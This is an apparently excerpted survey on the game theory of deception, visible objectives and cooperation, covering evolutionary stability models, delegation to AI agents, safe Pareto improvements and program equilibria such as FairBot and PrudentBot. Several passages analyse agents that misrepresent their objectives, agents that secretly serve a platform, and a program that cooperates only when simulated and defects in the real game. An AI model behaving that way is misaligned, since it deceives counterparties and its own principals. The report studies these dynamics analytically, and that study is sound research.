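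To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose that the incumbents are level-1 agents that count a loss of 1 for defecting on a cooperator. As the previous section explained, these agents defect against anyone who is not certain to cooperate. A newcomer that cannot deceive them earns at most 3 from them, and at most 3 on average from other newcomers. A newcomer of level n earns 4 if its deception succeeds, and at most 3 if it fails. Its average payoff is therefore at most

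3 + q(n, 1) × g − k_n

which is no more than 3 if g is at most k_n / q(n, 1). If this holds for every level, no deceiver can do better than the incumbents.

The condition is also necessary. If g exceeds c, some level gives a deceiver more than it costs. A newcomer at that level that is indifferent between all outcomes can defect when its deception succeeds and cooperate when it fails, and the incumbents cannot stop it.

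The table below gives the results for the prisoner's dilemma, where g is 1 and the incumbents earn 3. The level shown in each row is the best available.

| Deceiver's level | Cost | Chance of success | c | Deceiver earns | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 | Stable |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 3.2 | Unstable |

Suppose the level 3 in the last row became available to the population in the second row, where level 2 is a bad investment. Level 3 requires twice the investment of level 2 but works four times as often, so c would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and cooperation would become unstable. Showing that one form of deception isn't worth the investment therefore doesn't prove that agents are safe from a form that requires more.

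If g equals c, cooperation is stable under the formal statement, but the prisoner's dilemma payoffs suggest it isn't. Suppose that level 2 costs 0.5 and works half the time. A deceiver then averages 3 against incumbents, the same as incumbents earn against each other. But against a deceiver, another deceiver earns 2.5 while an incumbent averages only 1.5, so deceivers do slightly better overall. It is safer to require that g be less than c.

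Outcomes that are already Nash equilibria need no protection of this kind. In the stag hunt, for example, both hunters get 9 if they hunt the stag, which is more than either can get from any other outcome. Even a hunter that could make the other believe anything would want the other to hunt the stag, so hunting the stag is stable however easy deception is. It is also the only stable outcome. Aumann's analysis of a single game cast doubt on the hunters' promises, but in this analysis the ability to deceive gives nobody a lasting advantage.

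The condition can also benefit outsiders. In the previous section, two suppliers each earned 18 if they restricted their sales to 3 units. If only one supplier broke the restriction, it would sell 4.5 units and earn 20.25, a deviation gain of 2.25. If suppliers can choose quantities in half-units and can punish a rival by flooding the market, the restriction is stable only if the effective cost of deception is at least about 2.25. A lower cost would break up this cartel, and the suppliers' customers would pay less.

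### When undeceived agents sometimes see nothing

The results so far assume that agents see each other's objectives perfectly when there is no deception. Heller and Mohlin also consider the case where, without deception, each agent sees the other's type only with probability p and otherwise learns nothing about it. Efficient outcomes that are Nash equilibria remain stable for every p. But in games like the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is unstable for every p below 1, even if the drawbacks of deception are so large that no agent would ever try it.

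The most obvious threat to cooperation is a newcomer that always defects and doesn't try to hide it. Suppose incumbents defect when they recognise this newcomer, which happens with probability p, and cooperate when they don't. The newcomer earns 1 if recognised and 4 if not, for an average of 4 − 3p, which is above 3 only if p is below 1/3. It earns 3.4 on average at p = 0.2 but only 1.3 at p = 0.9. On this evidence, cooperation should survive if agents see one another's objectives more than a third of the time.

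Cooperation fails above 1/3 for a different reason, which depends on the incumbents' objectives. In a population where every agent has the same objective and counts defecting on a cooperator as a loss of L, an agent cooperates as long as it thinks the other agent will cooperate with probability at least 1/L.

If L is above 1, the incumbents tolerate some defection, and a newcomer can exploit them as the 60% cooperator did in the previous section, whether or not they recognise the newcomer. The newcomer doesn't need to deceive them or conceal anything, so c and p make no difference.

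If L is exactly 1, the incumbents tolerate no defection, which is what made cooperation stable when p was 1. But now suppose that p is 0.9 and that 1% of the population always defects. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An incumbent that sees nothing knows there is a 1% chance that it has met a defector. It values defection at 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98 and cooperation at 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, so it defects.
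2. An incumbent that recognises another incumbent knows there is a 10% chance that the other saw nothing and will defect. It values defection at 2.8 and cooperation at 2.7, so it defects too.
3. Everyone now defects, including incumbents that have recognised each other.

Even when they are rare, the newcomers make every incumbent too suspicious to cooperate, and they don't have to earn more than the incumbents to do so. If L is below 1, the incumbents would already prefer to defect. This argument covers only populations with a single objective of this form, but it shows why it doesn't matter how much deceiving lowers an agent's payoff, since the newcomers that pose the threat cannot deceive anyone.

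The next table combines these results for the prisoner's dilemma.

| Chance that undeceived agents see the objective | Deception cheap (c below 1) | Deception expensive (c above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Nothing is stable | Mutual cooperation is stable |
| p between 0 and 1 | Nothing is stable | Nothing is stable |
| p = 0 | Mutual defection is stable | Mutual defection is stable |

When p = 0, mutual defection lasts because newcomers of the same level can't recognise one another and a deceiver gains nothing from a population of committed defectors. In an earlier draft of *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2015) proved more generally that if deception always succeeds and agents of equal level can't see each other's objectives, every strict equilibrium in fixed actions is stable, whether or not it is efficient. The link between stability and efficiency therefore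 depends on agents of equal level seeing each other's true objectives, which is assumed in the model rather than explained.

### What instability predicts

A population without a stable outcome will not settle down, but its agents will not necessarily all deceive or defect. Heller and Mohlin leave such cases to future work, but they conjecture an endless cycle in which almost everyone is naive and plays efficiently for a time, until agents of different levels appear together and play inefficiently. Wiseman and Yilankaya found similar cycles in 2001 in a prisoner's dilemma with cheap talk.

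To calculate how such a cycle begins, suppose again that level 2 lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 and works half the time, and that deceivers cooperate with one another and with anyone they fail to deceive.

| Share of deceivers | Incumbents earn | Deceivers earn | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 2.85 | 3.15 | 2.88 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.95 | 2.60 |
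| Everyone | – | 2.70 | 2.70 |

The deceivers' advantage grows as they spread, because a successful deception lowers the victim's payoff by 3 and raises the deceiver's by only 1. Once they have taken over, everyone cooperates again, but each agent's payoff is 0.3 lower because of an ability it can no longer use on anyone. This population is not stable either, since a stable population in this game consists entirely of level-1 agents. A level-3 agent might deceive the deceivers in turn. An arms race in deception therefore happens between stable outcomes, if there are any.

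Instability also doesn't determine how quickly cooperation breaks down. When p is below 1, suppose that incumbents count a loss of 1.01 for defecting on a cooperator, so that they cooperate with anyone who is at least 99.01% likely to do the same. A newcomer can then defect 0.9% of the time without provoking them and earn 3.009. Cooperation is unstable by the formal definition, but newcomers with an advantage of 0.3% would take a long time to spread. These incumbents can also tolerate open defectors, as long as they make up less than about 1% of the population. A model that includes how fast agents copy one another and how often newcomers appear might predict long periods of cooperation where the static theory predicts none.

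### Populations in which some agents deceive others

Deceivers and their victims can coexist permanently in non-generic games. Heller and Mohlin show this for rock-paper-scissors, in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both 0. All their agents want to win, and higher-level agents always succeed in deceiving lower-level ones. When agents of different levels meet, the higher-level agent gets the other to play rock and plays paper itself. Agents of the same level play each action a third of the time.

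Suppose that each level costs 0.8 more than the one below. The population is then stable with 20% of agents at level 1, 60% at level 2 and 20% at level 3:

| Level | Share | Average from the game | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 60% | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

An agent at level 4 would win every time, but the 2.4 deducted for its ability would leave it with a payoff of −1.4. Deception occurs in 56% of meetings. Wins and losses cancel out across the population, so the deductions for ability bring the average payoff down to −0.8. It would be 0 if no agent had the ability to deceive.

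The loss can be even greater. If being at level 2 subtracts exactly 1 from an agent's fitness and being at level 3 subtracts more than 2, a stable population may consist almost entirely of level-2 agents. With 99% of agents at level 2, everyone's fitness is −0.99, close to the game's worst possible result of −1. Level-2 agents can use their ability in only 1% of their meetings. An agent without it would avoid losing 1 in fitness but would lose almost every game.

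Heller and Mohlin prove that fitness in a stable population cannot fall below the payoff an agent could guarantee itself with a fixed action, whatever its opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors this guarantee is −1, the payoff for a loss, so it gives no protection.

A slight change to the payoffs would make this coexistence unstable. Rock-paper-scissors would then be generic, and the only possible stable population would be one of level-1 agents who all play efficiently. But agents usually play more than one game, and Heller and Mohlin suggest that agents with different abilities could coexist if their success depended on many games and deception helped in only some of them.

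Coexistence is less fragile if objectives can depend on whom an agent meets. Heller and Mohlin illustrate this with a hawk-dove game in which two doves get 1 each and two hawks get 0. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets more than 1 and the dove gets between 0 and 1. Each agent wants to play dove with its own type and hawk with everyone else. A higher-level agent plays hawk against a lower-level one and deceives it into playing dove.

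For example, suppose that two doves earn 1 each when they meet. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 1.8, a gain of 0.8, and the dove earns 0.6, a loss of 0.4. Operating at level 2 lowers an agent's payoff by 0.6 and always works against level 1, while operating at level 3 lowers it by 1.3. The population is stable when half the agents are at level 1 and half are at level 2, with everyone earning 0.8. If level-2 agents became more common, they would have fewer victims and would earn less than level-1 agents. Such a mix is possible only if the hawk's gain is at least as large as the dove's loss. If the loss is larger, deceivers hurt their victims more than they help themselves, and they do better relative to level-1 agents as they become more common, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

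Objectives of this kind can also protect cooperation. Suppose level 2 lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 and always deceives level 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a level-2 deceiver would then earn 3.7 from level-1 cooperators. But suppose level 3 lowers the payoff by 0.6 and deceives a level-2 agent only one time in five. A population of only level-2 agents is then stable if they cooperate with their own type and defect against everyone else, earning 2.7 each. A level-3 deceiver gets 4 one time in five and at most 1 otherwise, so it earns no more than 1 on average after the 0.6 reduction. An agent that dropped to level 1 to avoid the 0.3 reduction would be treated as an outsider and earn at most 1.

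In this example, every agent permanently gives up some of its payoff to maintain an ability whose only use is defence. Herold and Kuzmics found that hostility to outsiders could preserve inefficient outcomes. Here, that hostility prevents agents from neglecting their defences.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Deception in this model is extremely powerful. The deceiver chooses what its victim believes, sees the victim's objective perfectly, and knows whether the deception has worked before choosing its own action. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that their stable outcomes would remain stable if deception were weaker. This is plausible, and knowing whether the deception has worked makes a large difference on its own. Suppose a level-2 agent, with a cost of 0.3 and a success rate of one half, has to commit to defecting before it knows whether its deception has worked. It earns 4 half the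 time and 1 the other half, which averages 2.2 after the cost, less than the 3 it could earn by being honest. It would need to succeed more than about 77% of the time to do better than the incumbents.

A referee suggested that a higher level in the same mathematics could instead represent higher social status. An agent of higher status sometimes wins a struggle and can then dictate the other agent's action, except for actions the other would never choose. Both interpretations fit because the model describes a power to select another agent's action. A false belief about objectives is only one possible source of that power, so little in the model is specific to deception.

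Heller and Mohlin also assume that victims do not learn to be suspicious, even though a deceived agent may believe that the deceiver will do something no agent in the population has ever done. They defend this by supposing that every deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears enough similar stories to learn how often they are false. This defence would be weaker for software agents that share their records. A firm running a thousand copies of the same purchasing agent, for example, could compare what suppliers had told all of them.

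More suspicious agents could make cooperation impossible. Suppose 1% of agents are deceivers who pass for incumbents half the time. An agent that looks like an incumbent is then a deceiver in about 0.5% of cases. The incumbents in the stability proof defect against anyone who is not certain to cooperate, so if they took this 0.5% into account, they would defect against one another too. In the model they keep cooperating because they never doubt what they see. Heller and Mohlin leave for later research a version they propose in which agents can mimic one another's signals and everyone draws correct conclusions from them.

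Another simplification is that one trait determines both how well an agent deceives and how well it avoids being deceived. The two abilities are probably related in people, since both require understanding what others think, but Heller and Mohlin acknowledge that the abilities are not identical. A developer could make a purchasing agent better at detecting false claims without making it any better at inventing them.

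When the two abilities are separate, agents have an incentive to give up detection once deceivers are gone. Suppose an agent can buy a detector for 0.1 that reduces a level-2 deceiver's success rate from 0.5 to 0.2. If every incumbent buys one, the effective cost of deception rises from 0.6 to 1.5 and deceivers stay away. But an agent without a detector then earns 3 instead of 2.9, so such agents spread until deception is profitable again. The auditor in the earlier example had the same problem, because it had no reason to check reports that were always true.

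Heller and Mohlin's other simplifications matter less. They find that their results for generic games stay much the same if lower-level agents have a small enough chance of deceiving higher-level ones. The results also hold if a deceiver has to use the same deception on all its victims instead of adapting it to each one.

The cost of deception is harder to justify outside biology. Heller and Mohlin give two reasons for it. The first is that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and studies have found that species living in larger groups tend to have larger brains. The second is that agents who learn their abilities instead of inheriting them have less time for other skills if they learn to deceive. Neither reason necessarily applies to an ability that a developer produces once and copies to any number of agents at almost no cost. In such a population c could be close to zero, and the only efficient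 outcomes to survive would be those from which no agent gains by deviating. If deceptive agents risked losing business when detected, the expected loss could act as the cost in the model, but it would depend on how well others could detect them.

Gauer and Kuzmics (2016) explain observability in another way, by letting agents give up some payoff to find out what their counterparties want. Each agent starts out uncertain about the other's objective and decides privately how hard to look. The model drops the assumption that honest agents see everything without effort, but it doesn't cover the effort needed to fake an objective. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2015) assume that agents can't observe objectives directly and instead see what happened in a few of their partner's past interactions. They suggest combining this with their model of deception, so that an agent could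 also falsify its record.

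## When developers and users choose the objectives

In the evolutionary models, objectives spread or die out according to their payoffs, and nobody chooses them. An AI agent gets its objective mostly from its principals, who are the developer that trains the model and the firm or user that writes its instructions. These principals can foresee how counterparties will respond to an objective and choose it for that reason. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* uses the term "delegation games" for situations in which several people each act through their own machine. Economists studied the same problem in the 1980s, with company owners as the principals and managers as the agents.

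### Choosing an objective to influence a rival

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, consider two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner first decides how much weight to give profit and sales revenue in the manager's pay. The managers, who know each other's incentives, then choose how much to sell. Vickers (1985) and Sklivas (1987) analysed similar games.

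Suppose the price is 15 minus the total quantity sold and each unit costs 5 to make, so the margin on a unit is 10 minus the total. If both agents maximise profit, each sells 3.33 units and earns its firm 11.1. Now A's owner tells its agent to maximise 60% of profit plus 40% of revenue. Because cost enters only the profit part, the agent behaves as though a unit cost 3 instead of 5. B's agent can see this and cuts its sales to 2.67. A's agent sells 4.67, and A's profit rises to 12.4. B's owner has the same option, and the table shows the profits that result, with A's first:

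| | B's agent maximises profit | B's agent also values revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent maximises profit** | 11.1, 11.1 | 7.1, 12.4 |
| **A's agent also values revenue** | 12.4, 7.1 | 8, 8 |

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more if its agent values revenue, whatever the other owner does. The 60% mixture is also the equilibrium when the owners can choose any mixture, so each agent sells 4 units and each firm earns 8. The two suppliers in the evolutionary example reached the same kind of result by imitation, whereas these owners can calculate it in advance. Customers benefit because the price falls from 8.33 to 7.

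If the firms compete on price, the effect on profits reverses. Suppose their products differ a little, and each firm's unit sales equal 16.5 minus its own markup plus half its rival's. Agents that maximise profit set a markup of 11 and earn 121 each. But a firm that visibly commits to a higher price leads its rival to raise its price too, so each owner wants a less aggressive agent. The markup rises to 12 and each firm earns 126, at the customers' expense. Whether visible objectives help or hurt the principals therefore depends on how their counterparties respond.

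Fershtman and Judd also show that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. In the quantity example, an owner with one rival would have its agent act as though a unit cost 2 less than it does. With nine rivals, the difference falls to about 0.9.

Owners' uncertainty about the market also matters. If an owner knew the state of the market in advance, it could order its agent to sell 3.33 units, and no rival could influence an agent with a fixed order. It would then also be an equilibrium for both firms to earn 11.1, and Fershtman and Judd think owners would be more likely to settle on it. An owner that doesn't know the market wants an agent that can adapt, but a rival can influence such an agent. The same is presumably true of users who delegate to AI agents because they cannot foresee what the agents will find.

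No agent misstates its objective in these examples. B's agent sees the objective of A's agent and correctly predicts its choice, but B would be wrong to infer that A's owner wants revenue for its own sake. Disclosure removes the incentive to misstate an objective but creates an incentive to choose one for its effect on others.

The same incentive can make a negotiation fail. Suppose one principal instructs its purchasing agent to refuse any share below 55 of the discount of 100. If the other agent can see this, it does best to accept 45. If both principals give this instruction at the same time, the agents reach no deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

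### Instructions that the rival cannot see

If B's agent can't see A's objective and expects A's agent to maximise profit, it sells 3.33 units whatever objective A's owner has chosen. If A's owner still rewards revenue, A sells 4.33 units and earns 10.1, less than the 11.1 it would earn by maximising profit. If both owners start with agents that value revenue, either can secretly switch its agent to profit and earn 9 instead of 8. Both then switch, and each earns 11.1. In this game, hiding objectives makes both firms better off, which contradicts the fourth premise in the case for disclosure.

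Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asks whether a contract that rivals cannot observe can commit an agent. He argues that it cannot, meaning that it leaves the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged, if two conditions are common knowledge: a contract exists that solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions will typically fail. When they do, terms that the principal includes only to motivate the agent or to share risk may also commit the agent in its dealings with others.

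A counterparty may know how a popular AI model tends to behave without having seen a particular user's instructions, so the developer's training could commit all the model's users to that behavior. That commitment may not suit them. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that current training largely aims at helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which don't specify how an agent should protect its principal's strategic interests while exchanging information.

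A's owner would do best by showing one objective and installing another. If B's agent believes that A's agent values revenue, it sells 2.67 units. If A's agent secretly maximises profit, it then sells 3.67 units and earns 13.4, more than the 12.4 it would earn if the displayed objective were real. The owner, rather than the agent, now has the incentive to deceive. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know one another's true incentives, partly because firms seldom alter contracts and managers would learn them through repeated play. A user can rewrite an AI agent's instructions between deals, so past dealings are a less reliable guide to its current objective.

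An agent's objective can also differ from its principal's interest. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) discusses work by Kolumbus and Nisan in which a user can gain by misreporting its aims to its own learning agent. Such an agent could disclose its objective honestly and still mislead everyone about its user's aims. The paper also warns that an agent run by a platform may answer to the platform, and describes certifying an agent's loyalty as an open problem.

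### Objectives that leave every principal at least as well off

Principals that choose objectives jointly can do better than the owners above. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the example of two countries that claim the same desert and leave the decision to representatives. Each representative chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight.

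The countries could instead tell their representatives not to raise armies, and to treat two conflicting demands as though they still meant war:

| | With armies | Without armies, true payoffs | Without armies, payoffs the representatives use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| **Only A demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only B demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

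The first and last columns are identical, so the representatives should make demands exactly as often as before. The only change is that war gives way to a harmless outcome worth 1 to each country. Neither country has to predict how often that will happen. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. It depends on these conditions:

- The instructions are public and binding, and each takes effect only if the other principal gives a matching one.
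- The agents never choose an action that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- Once such actions are gone, the agents play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each side's payoffs.
- Each possible outcome under the new instructions is at least as good for every principal as the corresponding outcome under the old ones.

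The second condition becomes implausible if the agents can make further commitments of their own. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that giving the new instructions can be an equilibrium between the principals if the original game already gives each principal at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other side could hold it to.

Sometimes one principal can make the change alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource that the second one controls. The first robot gains by stealing, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and adjust the robot's objective so that its remaining choice, which project to work on, keeps the same structure. The second robot then allows free access, and both owners are better off whichever projects the robots choose.

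These agents pursue objectives that their principals don't share, and everyone knows it. Requiring every agent to have its principal's true objective would therefore rule out some improvements that harm neither principal. But the representatives must really have the objectives they display. In the equilibrium where each demands the desert a quarter of the time, the new instructions give each country 1 on average. If A's representative secretly used the true payoffs, it would always make the demand, and A would average 1.75 while B averaged only 0.25.

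*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on promises: if one side breaks a promise, the other can detect it afterwards. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the principals' programs renegotiate whenever their first choices would lead to an inefficient outcome.

Changing the agents' objectives is not always enough. It works in the desert example because the representatives would never have chosen to go without armies, which left unused outcomes for the principals to substitute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that changed objectives can't produce an improvement of this kind if a game has no unused actions, though payments between the principals sometimes can. In one of their games, the agents choose between symbols, and the principals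 commit in advance to the actions and payments that each pair of symbols will trigger. One principal's payoffs of −9, 1 and 3 rise to −6, 2 and 3.6, its best payoff stays at 6, and the other principal loses nothing.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made symbolic improvements much more frequent and larger, but tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because payments can shift gains from one principal to the other. Changing objectives tended to make bargaining easier.

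An improvement is safe only for the principals in the game. The two firms in the quantity example could give matching instructions to sell 2.5 units each, which would raise the price to 10 and earn each firm 12.5. Their customers would be worse off than under any of the outcomes above. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the method to someone who decides which game others will play, and a market designer could in principle include customers among those who must not be made worse off.

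### Whether the evolutionary results apply to AI agents

Principals copy objectives as well as designing them. If one company's purchasing agent gets good prices, others will adopt it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reviews a simulation in which people could act for themselves or delegate, and choosing a pre-defined agent was the most beneficial option in the long run. In related behavioural experiments, delegation seemed to work as a commitment, because people could not change course in response to others. These results suggest that delegation can spread, but there is still little direct evidence about which objectives will spread with it. Applying the evolutionary models to AI agents is therefore an inference that depends on how well the models' assumptions hold.

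The models assume that an objective spreads according to its payoff in the game. Users may instead choose agents by price or ratings, and developers may keep whatever scores well in training. Suppose users pick the agents that beat their counterparties by the widest margin. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector's margin is 4 and its victim's is −4, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give a margin of 0. Newcomers that recognise one another and cooperate gain nothing by this measure, so making objectives visible no longer moves the population away from mutual defection. The link between visibility and efficiency holds only for the payoff that people use to select agents.

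Most of the models also assume that agents meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, drop this assumption but keep objectives hidden. Their index of assortativity is the probability that an agent with a given objective meets another with that objective, minus the probability that an agent with a different objective meets one with that objective, when newcomers are very rare. The index is 0 under random matching and 1 if agents meet only their own kind. The objective that withstands newcomers combines the agent's own payoff with the payoff it would get if both sides acted as it does, and the weight on the second payoff equals the index.

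In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the better choice under this objective once the index exceeds 1/3. If the index is 0.5, a rare cooperator among defectors meets another cooperator half the time and earns 1.5 on average, while defectors earn 1. A rare defector among cooperators earns 2.5 on average, less than the cooperators' 3. Non-random matching therefore overturns the result that hidden objectives lead to mutual defection, even without disclosure. Alger and Weibull assume that agents play an equilibrium, and their result doesn't rule out other objectives that lead to the same behaviour.

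Having many copies of a few models in a market doesn't by itself raise the index. If 90% of agents share an objective and all agents meet at random, every agent has a 90% chance of meeting one with that objective, whatever its own, so the index is zero. The index rises only if agents with the same objective meet more often than they would by chance, for example because a platform pairs agents from the same developer. Even then, copies of one model may have different objectives if their users give them different instructions.

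Concentration could still matter if a developer sets the objective of all its copies at once. Suppose its copies make up a share s of the population, agents meet at random and all other agents defect. The copies earn 3s on average if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so a developer that wants its copies to do well prefers cooperation when s exceeds 1/3. A user choosing for a single copy would still gain 1 by having it defect. Copies in the same market could therefore cooperate if developers fix the objective but defect if users can change it.

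Another assumption is that any objective can appear. If developers train all available models to avoid exploiting others, cooperation might last even with hidden objectives, because no defector would appear to disrupt it. But the population may also lack newcomers that could move it out of an inefficient outcome, as with the two suppliers that could vary only a sales bonus. However, AI agents could easily have objectives that depend on whom they meet, since a line of instructions might tell an agent to deal fairly only with its own kind. Herold and Kuzmics's result would then apply, and visible objectives could sustain almost any outcome, including inefficient ones.

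The models also assume that play reaches equilibrium before selection changes the population. This may fail if developers release new versions faster than counterparties learn how to respond. Suppose a new model exploits cooperators, earning 4 per meeting until they learn to defect against it and 1 afterwards. If its developer replaces it while fewer than a third of its meetings have come after they learned, it averages more than 3 and can spread. Cooperation that was stable with visible objectives would then be unstable, because seeing an objective protects an agent only once it has learned how to respond. Agents that pool their experience might learn fast enough to prevent this.

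In Heller and Mohlin's model, cooperation is protected only if deception is costly, and for software the cost per meeting depends on how widely the agent is used. Suppose the ability to deceive costs 1,000,000 to develop, measured in the game's payoffs, and works half the time. Spread over 100,000 meetings, it costs 10 per meeting, and dividing by the success rate gives an effective cost of 20. Over 10 million meetings, the effective cost falls to 0.2, which is below the deviation gain of 1, so mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma becomes unstable. Wide deployment also carries a risk for the deceiver, because counterparties that catch one copy may stop trusting all the others if they can recognise copies of the same model.

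## Seeing an agent's program or past conduct instead of its objective

A counterparty that knows an agent's objective still has to work out what the agent will do. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, two agents that care only about their own payoffs both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each by cooperating. But if the agents are programs that can read each other's code before acting, each learns how the other will respond to it, which can support cooperation even though both objectives favour defection.

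A binding promise from one side would not be enough, because B does best by defecting against a program that always cooperates. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no commitment by one agent alone leads to mutual cooperation in this game. Each agent's cooperation has to depend on the other's.

### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyses a game in which each principal submits a program, and each program can read the others before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no principal can gain by replacing only its own. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

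If both principals submit this program, the texts match and each earns 3. If B's principal submits anything else, A's program finds a difference and defects, so B earns at most 1. Neither principal can gain by switching, and neither program contains information about what the other principal wants.

The programs have to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will defect on each other if one has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If two principals wrote the same rule independently, their programs would almost certainly defect on each other. A principal could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would include only those that someone had thought of in advance.

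### Programs that look for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what the other program does, however it is written. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects on it.

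When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular. Mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. The argument is:

1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
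2. If S is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so S is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the two programs' code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and often for FairBots that use different axioms. A real program can't search forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that a version that checks every proof up to a large enough length gives the same result. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also derives the equilibrium between two FairBots. If another program replaced one of them, it would face defection and earn 1 if it defected, and could earn at most 3 if it cooperated.

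FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore construct PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what each program in the left-hand column earns.

| | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against the exact-copy program | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
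|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy program** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. An agent that saw only PrudentBot's record against programs like FairBot could easily think it more cooperative than it is.

### Programs that run each other

A program could also run the other program instead of proving what it will do. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever acts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this problem with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other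 player's last move.

If ε is 0.05 and both principals submit this program, the simulations go 19 deep on average before one of the programs cooperates outright. Each program above it copies that choice, so both submitted programs always cooperate.

If B's principal submits a program that cooperates with probability x, A's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and B earns 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x on average. As long as ε is below 2/3, B earns the most when its program always cooperates (x = 1). At ε = 0.05, B earns 3 with a program that always cooperates and 1.15 with one that always defects.

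This calculation assumes that B's program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. If the program could detect which one it was in, it could cooperate whenever A's program simulated it and defect in the real game, for a payoff of 4.

Adding a third player causes further problems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the process may never end. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, avoids this, but A may then be unable to tell whom to punish, because if it sees B defect in a simulation, B may only have been punishing C.

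Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program can then run all the others at shallower depths, so the process stops. The programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff, the lowest the others could hold it to. No simulation-based programs can sustain all of these payoffs without the shared randomness.

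### Good and bad equilibria

Tennenholtz proved that a combination of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could achieve it by choosing their actions independently and it gives each player at least its minimax payoff. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, so the theorem allows much worse outcomes than mutual cooperation. If both programs cooperate 10% of the time with an exact copy and always defect against any other program, they earn 1.2 each, and a principal that switched programs would earn at most 1. An unequal arrangement can also be stable. If A always cooperates and B cooperates only 40% of the time, A earns 1.2 and B earns 3.6. A's principal accepts this because B's program would defect against any replacement.

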